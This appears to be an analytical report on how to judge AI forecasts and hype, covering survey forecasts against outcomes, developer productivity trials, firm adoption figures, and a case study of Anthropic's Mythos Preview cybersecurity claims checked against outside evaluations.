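A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked the same people for both kinds of forecast, so the two can be compared. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Most had heard of it through the website's newsletter or posts on X. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they were hardly typical of the public.

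Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. A second figure in the second column is the value after OpenAI announced its o3 model, while the survey was still open.

| Question | When people answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
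| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

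The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact, though the FrontierMath result was partly luck. People who answered before the o3 announcement predicted well below the final score, and those who answered after it predicted somewhat above, so the errors partly cancelled out. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills.

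Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped the fourth category, persuasion, from its framework. The three forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering "50%" every time, but three questions are too few to judge much about the respondents' skill.

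The largest miss was on revenue, which came to almost twice the median forecast. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70% to 87% for the five benchmarks.

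The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. AI improved enormously in 2025 and still hardly featured among Americans' main worries, which fits the idea that effects lag behind capability. The revenue figures contradict that idea, and anyone who had lowered a revenue forecast because "effects always take longer" would have made the forecast less accurate.

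However, revenue comes early in the path from what AI can do to what it changes. It shows that companies had turned their models into products customers were willing to pay for, but not what the customers got for their money. A firm can buy 500 subscriptions in an afternoon but may take years to change how its staff work.

### Programmers at work

Software development offers the best evidence on the later steps, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record most of what they do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, where they had worked for an average of five years. The trial then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Because the developers defined the tasks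 beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. After the experiment, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing too far from the slowdown. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the tools dated from the first half of 2025. The trial provides stronger evidence that people misjudge how much time the tools save them, which matters for every company announcement that relies on employees' own estimates.

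METR started a larger study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results as speed-ups of "-18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

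For its second study, METR had trouble finding developers who were willing to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. The study therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. Neither the original 19% slowdown nor the 18% reduction is a reliable estimate of AI's effect in 2026.

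### Doubling the output of a software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a mid-sized software company's records to study 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before merging.

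The number of pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this growth might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate of AI's effect was a factor of 1.46. Developers gained only about 12% when they started using AI, and the rest came with months of use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact effect remains uncertain. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

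Developers could have gamed a target like this by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but they apparently didn't, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The extra code did create more work for reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though it would not reveal code that becomes hard to maintain in a few years.

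Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This helps reconcile the study with METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, old projects. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on spending. Over nine months, monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

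### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect from code to published software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised it by 140%, and agents that work on their own by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (published versions of a program) rose by only 30%.

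Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the gap between commits and releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work on their own, because these agents can't release software directly. The 30% therefore comes from the first two types of tool, which increased commits by 140%, so the gap is still large.

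Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Someone has to review the code, test it and decide whether to publish it, and AI had not made these people much faster. In economic terms, the extent to which one input can replace another is the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither is much use without more of the other. A simplified version of their model with a single stage looks like this:

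output = (½·A^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code and H is the human effort that goes into turning it into a product, both set to 1 at the start. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, but the equal weights are invented. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. A 180% increase in code raises output by 24%, and even an infinite amount would raise it by only 26%. Under these conditions, further improvements in writing code add very little output unless the human part also changes.

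More releases don't necessarily lead to more use, either. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

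Workers' estimates suggest a similar gap between activity and value. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it without AI. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could find public results for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

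### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of AI adoption vary so widely that both optimists and sceptics can find one that supports their view. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau, shows how much the estimates depend on firm size. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares adoption by firms with adoption by individual workers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had taken part in the bank's training programme.

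| Group | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American firms, each counted equally | Winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| American firms, weighted by number of employees | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Americans using generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% |
| Firms in the executives' survey | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| Small businesses from the Goldman Sachs programme | August 2026 | 86% |

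The first two figures come from the same survey. Large firms use AI more, so weighting by employees nearly doubles the result. We can learn little about small businesses in general from the last figure, because owners who join a training programme are unlikely to be typical. Only 15% of those surveyed had fully integrated AI into their main operations.

The Census Bureau asks firms about their AI use every two weeks, so its figures are the most useful for following a trend. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. It was 25.0% at the start of November, after an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question.

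An earlier change in wording made a larger difference. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use at large companies seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. At that time the Census Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", and in November 2025 it began asking about any business function. Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the broader wording, use at firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The new question largely explains the jump from 12% to 30% but not the later rise to 40.7%, and the 2025 dip was not the start of a decline.

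Firms predicted their own adoption fairly well. In the winter of 2025–26, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and 21.8% were using it in late July. Adoption was easier to predict than most of AI's effects, because firms were describing their own plans for the near future.

Wider adoption has not had large effects on profits or jobs so far. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% on average, while employees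 expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

These surveys would miss a recent change, because the three years they cover, ending in early 2026, include two in which AI agents barely worked. Executives may also not notice a small gain among everything else that affects a business. But the claim that AI has already transformed the average firm has very little support.

### The case for slow effects

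Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also wrote the list of eighteen pitfalls, make the best-known general argument for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can remain in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

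"AI as Normal Technology" separates four processes: inventing methods, building products, individuals adopting those products, and whole organisations and societies adapting to them. Each has its own speed, and progress in methods doesn't automatically make organisations and societies adapt faster. Factory owners began replacing steam engines with electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but gained little for decades because they left the rest of the factory unchanged. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and the flow of work around many small motors.

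Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic made to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent hospital test, it missed two thirds of the cases. Hospitals have good reasons to test such tools slowly, and those reasons still apply when language models improve.

Rodney Brooks makes a similar argument in a 2026 essay on the time scales of development and deployment. Self-driving cars, which he has followed for decades, show how long the gap between the two can be. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself along a motorway, and Waymo began selling driverless rides to the public 33 years later. However, much of that time went into making the cars reliable, which is as much a matter of capability as of deployment. Once a language model becomes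 reliable, it can reach millions of customers through an app they already have, while a taxi company has to buy cars and win over one city after another.

Ramez Naam applies the distinction to AI research. People who expect an intelligence explosion assume that higher scores on coding and research benchmarks will lead to faster research. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam looked at how OpenAI's models performed on real internal research tasks and found the results roughly flat, although benchmark scores had kept rising. If he is right, even the companies that build AI, with the best access and the most skilled users, have trouble turning higher benchmark scores into faster research.

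Results on real tasks deserve more weight than benchmark scores because they are closer to the effect in question. But a success rate can stay flat even as models do more of the work, because researchers may give harder tasks to better models. Strict marking can also hide progress. Naam's reading is a good reason to doubt that an explosion was already under way, but it is weaker evidence about the following year.

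### Could the steps become shorter?

One reply is that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Demirer and colleagues say its fast spread is one of the things that distinguish it, citing research that found people adopted it faster than personal computers or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons count people who hardly use it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

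Both sides describe the same facts but disagree about which measure predicts the effects. Hours of use are probably the better guide to present productivity. The number of people who have tried AI may be a better guide to how quickly use could grow when the tools improve, since those people already have accounts and some idea of what the tools are good for.

Another reply is that AI could do some of the reorganising itself. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI systems that could join a company like a remote employee. Earlier tools required firms to change their procedures, but a system that can read email, use the company's software and ask questions would need much less preparation. He expected many firms to skip the weaker tools for this reason, so the economic effect could arrive quite suddenly.

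The company that He and colleagues studied provides some evidence for this. Human review was the obvious bottleneck once AI was writing most of the code, and within a year AI was reviewing most of it too. A model of production that treats human effort as fixed would not have predicted this change. The company could make the change quickly because code review happens entirely on computers and needs nobody else's permission. A drug company can't hand its clinical trials to a language model, because patients have to take the drug and doctors have to wait for the results.

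Automated research might shorten the early steps much more than the late ones. If AI speeds up its own development, as METR thinks it probably has at Anthropic, better and cheaper models will arrive sooner and remove some obstacles to reliability and adoption. But licensing rules, building permits and five-year contracts will mostly remain. A forecaster can therefore expect fast research but slow changes in hospitals, and should say which steps will become shorter and why.

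### One sentence, two claims

Faisal's headline about METR's updated time horizons, "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work", is roughly accurate as a claim about what AI can do. It leaves out that the models succeed only about half the time, and only on the kind of task METR uses, but readers could find both limits in the article's source.

The measurement behind the same sentence doesn't show that a company can hand a week of an employee's work to a machine, though many readers will take the sentence to mean that. Half of such attempts fail, and someone has to find out which ones. Most people's weeks also consist of many small jobs that depend on colleagues, customers and things nobody has written down, and very few of METR's tasks are like that. The sentence supports a forecast about employment only with further evidence about reliability, cost, adoption and how employers respond.

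The two meanings become easier to judge when someone writes them as separate forecasts:

> By the end of 2027, the best model will complete at least 80% of METR's software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours.

> By the end of 2029, American companies will employ at least 10% fewer programmers than in 2026, according to official statistics.

The thresholds are invented, and both forecasts still need a probability. A reader can judge the first mainly from the trend in time horizons. That trend is only a starting point for judging the second, and past changes in programmers' employment are at least as relevant. A recession could also make the second forecast come true, so its success would not show that AI had caused the fall in employment. Many people confused claims about capability with claims about employment when they took Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code for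 a prediction about programmers' jobs.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. "Nine in ten executives report no effect of AI on productivity" is a well-supported statement about firms in the three years up to early 2026. It doesn't show that AI can't do useful work, and anyone who used it to predict low benchmark scores or falling revenue for AI companies would probably have been wrong.

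## How well do the markers work together, on optimists and sceptics alike?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model's capabilities and warned about how such models might affect the world. Within days, critics called the announcement marketing. Outsiders have since tested the model, so readers can now compare the judgement they would have reached that day using the markers with what happened.

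### The Mythos Preview announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also claimed AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, with possibly severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

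Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to the general public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair important software first. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days.

Most of the evidence was secret. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99% of the flaws still had no fix, so describing them would have been irresponsible. They conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes, which are short codes calculated from documents. Anthropic promised to publish the documents no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw. Anyone can then recalculate the codes to confirm that the documents existed in April.

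Willison (2026) sided with Anthropic on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that he felt "played". He objected that the tests had run with an important protection switched off, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports the same charge from the head of Anthropic's main competitor.

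### What the markers showed on the day

Outsiders could check only part of the announcement. They could eventually count the flaws and see whether the promised report appeared by 6 July. But Anthropic gave no date, threshold or probability for the spread of these abilities or for the severe consequences.

It also relied mainly on a comparison between Mythos Preview and one earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, rather than on a measured trend. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic's system card disclosed that the test left out some of the browser's defences, and that nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Without those two flaws, the rate of full success fell from 72% to 4.4%. Readers of the system card could therefore see that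 the model had improved a great deal, but that the headline figure depended heavily on the test conditions.

Hardly anyone outside could repeat the tests, and the comparison with "the most skilled humans" came without a human baseline.

Anthropic had a lot to gain from being believed, and it could have issued the same warning about an ordinary model, so the warning was weak evidence. It would have been much less willing to give an ordinary model to its competitors Google and Microsoft and to dozens of security teams, who would soon have noticed. Its leaders' record did little to make the warning more credible, since several of them, including Dario Amodei, had worked on OpenAI's exaggerated warning about GPT-2 in 2019.

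A careful reader could have concluded on 7 April that the model was probably a real advance in computer security, though how large an advance was uncertain. The announcement gave no basis for predicting how much damage such models would do.

### What outsiders found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published independent results the same month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first to finish a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

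AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated networks in its tests had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Marcus had made a similar objection to Anthropic's own tests, and on this point he was right.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the model. The new version finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the first simulation could be luck, since two equally good versions that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The success on the second simulation is better evidence of progress.

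AISI had estimated in February that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic helped to found, instead described current models' security skills as following a long-standing trend, without an unexpected jump. An industry that wants to avoid hasty regulation has a reason to describe progress this way, though companies also have a reason to announce a leap when they release a new model.

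Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) helps explain the disagreement by separating two skills. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well models exploit known flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some people who had thought the two models equal were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

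Epoch was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations published was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also paid for an enormous search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already searched the code with other AI tools. Only one of the five was a vulnerability, and its severity was low.

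### What each side got wrong

Marcus's "incrementally better" does not fit the results on exploitation. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, made a similar judgment from a single benchmark, calling a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% solid but incremental. That rise means the model failed about half as often, and Epoch considers the test essentially saturated, so a larger gain might not have been possible.

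In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. Epoch's evidence leaves this open, so his denial was also too strong. His complaint that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust was better founded.

Anthropic delivered its public report on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days. In this update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners claimed to have found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had separately searched over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings there as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

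That is less impressive than a figure Anthropic gave in April, when its contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The code's maintainers were stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among findings rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws probably holds after either correction, because 62.4% of 6,202 is still nearly 3,900, but the model clearly overrated the severity of many findings.

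Garrity also questioned Anthropic's later claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, because its public ledger contained more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. This objection isn't strong, because withdrawn findings made up 9% of the ledger, about the share expected if 91.4% of findings were real. A better objection is that Anthropic's true positives include duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix, so a high rate does not mean that each finding was new or worth fixing.

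The share of flaws that developers have fixed depends on which findings are included. Garrity counted 202 fixes after five months. That is 0.8% of all 26,153 findings, most of which nobody had reviewed, but about 9% of the roughly 2,300 that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, which would be about 18% of the smaller group, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. He also has an interest in this market, because he works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but readers can check his arithmetic against the ledger.

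### The missing catastrophe

In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and a public version, Claude Fable 5. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw a familiar routine of "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that the world had not ended. The release was consistent with the original announcement, since Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards, and *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as limiting its users in an unprecedented way. But Marcus had some reason for suspicion, because the release came only 18 days after Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards.

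The first data on damage are undramatic. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI, or 1.3%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* notes that this is about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. The threat-tracking company Recorded Future (2026) concluded that attackers mostly used AI to support their existing methods in the first half of the year.

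Defenders' work changed more visibly. According to Epoch AI (2026), large organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement.

None of this refutes Anthropic's warning, because Anthropic restricted the model to prevent attacks. But Anthropic can't cite the quiet months as proof that the restriction worked without knowing how many attacks there would have been if anyone could have used the model from April. The figures also exclude undetected attacks and cover less than three months after the announcement.

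Marcus had made the charge of hype, but he had also taken the danger seriously. In another response to the announcement, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he admitted that he couldn't tell how bad the situation was and called for regulation.

### Three sceptical claims

Marcus made a much broader sceptical claim in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay in the magazine *Nautilus* on 10 March 2022. He argued that larger neural networks alone would not produce trustworthy intelligence, and that researchers should combine them with the older approach of explicit symbols and rules. The title is more definite than the text, where he wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits".

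The essay gave no date, threshold or probability. But it cited research in which larger models had become more fluent without becoming much more truthful, so readers could check its evidence about the present. Marcus also stood to gain if readers believed him, since he had long promoted the alternative he recommended.

Minerva's surprise result on the MATH benchmark came less than four months later, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Readers who had expected progress in reasoning to stall were badly wrong. But Marcus was right that false statements would remain a problem, and developers did stop relying on size alone. They trained models to reason at length and connected them to other software, including proof checkers like Lean, which are the kind of symbolic program he favoured. He can claim some credit for that, though few readers in 2022 would have taken "wall" to mean a problem that engineers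 would partly get around while scores kept rising.

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. He concluded that a model trained only on text would never learn this, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun deserves credit for naming a clear task, but he offered no test that models had failed, and he used the word "never".

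The economist Bryan Caplan tested ChatGPT in January 2023 by giving it one of his midterm exams, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, at even odds, that no AI would be able to get As on five of six such exams by the end of January 2029. Caplan had won every public bet he had settled by then. That March, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm, and Caplan admitted he now expected to lose.

Caplan's claim did well on most markers, yet it failed the fastest. The test was real and the terms of the bet were exact, but a D in January showed only what one model could do then. To predict what models could do by 2029, he also needed evidence about how quickly they were improving. Marcus's and LeCun's predictions lacked that evidence too. A sceptic's example of a system failing and a company's example of it succeeding both show only what the system could do at the time.

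### Ten claims compared

The table lists five optimistic claims above five sceptical ones. The only one not discussed earlier in this report is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. For sceptical claims, the test column shows whether the claimant tested the system's failure in a way that others could repeat.

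| Claim | Date and threshold | Measured trend | Repeatable test | Claimant's gain | Record at the time | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists | Date only | Partly | No | Some | Strong | Both | Failed; radiologists still in demand |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis by 2020 | Yes | No | No | Large | Poor | Both | Failed |
| *New York Times* article, 2022: chatbots will become truly conversational | No | No | No | Small | Unknown | Capability | Largely true within months |
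| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code in 3–6 months | Mostly | No | No | Large | Unverified | Impact | Late on most readings |
| Anthropic, 2026: Mythos is a leap in security skills | Partly | No | Not on the day | Large | Mixed | Both | True for exploiting flaws, unclear for finding them; damage not seen by mid-2026 |
| Brooks, 2018: no true driverless taxi service before 2032 | Yes | No | No | Some | Too early | Both | Disputed |
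| LeCun, 2022: text alone can't teach simple physics | Threshold only | No | No | Some | Strong | Capability | Failed within about a year |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | No | Partly | Partly | Some | Mixed | Capability | Mostly failed; right about false statements |
| Caplan, 2023: no AI gets As on five of six exams by 2029 | Yes | No | Yes, once | Small | Excellent, on other subjects | Capability | Almost certainly failed |
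| Marcus, for 2025: no AI does more than four of ten hard tasks | Yes | No | No | Some | Mixed | Capability | True |

No marker separates the accurate predictions from the failed ones here. The claim about chatbots had almost nothing in its favour and largely came true, while the three people with the best records were all wrong. Two of them, Hinton and LeCun, had shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, but Hinton overestimated what the networks would do and LeCun underestimated it.

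This sample was chosen by hand, partly because the cases are well known and instructive, so it can't give error rates for any marker, or for optimists and sceptics. Someone else could choose ten claims that make every marker look excellent. The ratings were also made in hindsight, and it is easy to call evidence "partly" a trend after learning the outcome.

To measure the markers' error rates, researchers would need a blind test on forecasts that were not chosen for being interesting. They could list every forecast about AI, including predictions that nothing would happen, in certain newspapers, earnings calls and podcasts from 2015 to 2023, then draw a random sample from that list. They would remove names and dates where possible before anyone rated the markers, though almost all raters would still recognise famous forecasts, such as the one about a million robotaxis.

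The sample size needed depends on how well the marker separates true claims from false ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a marker that appears in 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones, researchers would need about 42 of each (at the usual 5% significance level). If those rates were 50% and 40%, they would need nearly 390 of each. They would need more if the claims had a common cause, as those about self-driving cars do, and many more to test how six markers work in combination.

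### Why the markers don't add up

The likelihood ratios of several markers can be multiplied only if the markers are independent among true claims and also among false ones, which they rarely are. For example, people who base a forecast on a measured trend usually give a number and a date too, because the chart already contains both. A reader who counts these as three separate good signs may be overconfident.

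In the invented example of 100 claims, 40 of them true, a named independent test appeared in 24 true claims and 18 false ones, for a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose a measured trend appears in the same numbers of true and false claims, and that both markers appear together in 20 true claims and 14 false ones. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4, which implies a 73% probability that a claim with both markers is true. But only 20 of the 34 claims with both markers are true, or 59%. A claim known to have one marker already had a 57% chance of being true, so finding the second added almost nothing.

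Warning signs overlap in the same way. On 7 April, outsiders couldn't repeat Anthropic's tests, count most of the flaws or compare the model with human experts. All three problems followed from Anthropic's decision to keep the model and most of the flaws secret, so a reader who counted them as separate reasons for doubt would have become far too sceptical.

Some markers also change how much others matter. A claimant's stake in the claim matters a lot when the claimant is the only source, but hardly at all for a mathematical proof that anyone can check. A scoring system that gives each marker a fixed number of points can't account for this. Instead, a reader can ask how much more likely each new marker would be if the claim were true than if it were false, given what they already know.

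### When promoters learn the markers

Markers can also stop working once people know about them. If investors start to trust forecasts with dates, promoters will add dates, and will prefer ones that fall after they have sold their shares. If journalists ask for outside testing, companies can pick a friendly tester or publish only the favourable results. Suppose a marker once appeared in 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and imitators raise the second figure to 50%. Its likelihood ratio drops from 2 to 1.2, so with a base rate of 40%, finding the marker raises the probability that a claim is true to only 44%.

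Sceptics can imitate markers too, for example by publishing a long list of precise predictions that almost everyone already expects to come true.

The markers that keep their value are hard to fake without a working product. Anyone can put a trend line on a slide, but a company with a weak model would struggle to win praise for it from a rival's engineers. Anthropic's hashes fall between these two. The company could not have invented a flaw in August and passed it off as an April discovery, but a hash doesn't show how serious the flaw is or how many worthless reports came with it.

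### Is "hype" the wrong frame?

*Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* grants that correcting false claims is important, but argues that most of the harm would remain even if every false claim about AI disappeared. One of its examples is the US State Department's use of AI to search social media for reasons to cancel students' visas. Such a tool will flag the wrong people, but if the aim is to make students afraid to speak, its mistakes may even serve that purpose. Another example is that employers can hold down wages by convincing workers that AI could replace them, whether or not it could. A cheap, mediocre service may also drive out a better one, as cheap furniture has done.

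The essay is right that "does it work as advertised?" is only one question about a technology. Mythos Preview, for example, would be more dangerous if Anthropic's claims about it were true than if they were false. Confirming that a claim isn't hype may therefore reveal a bigger problem than a disappointing product.

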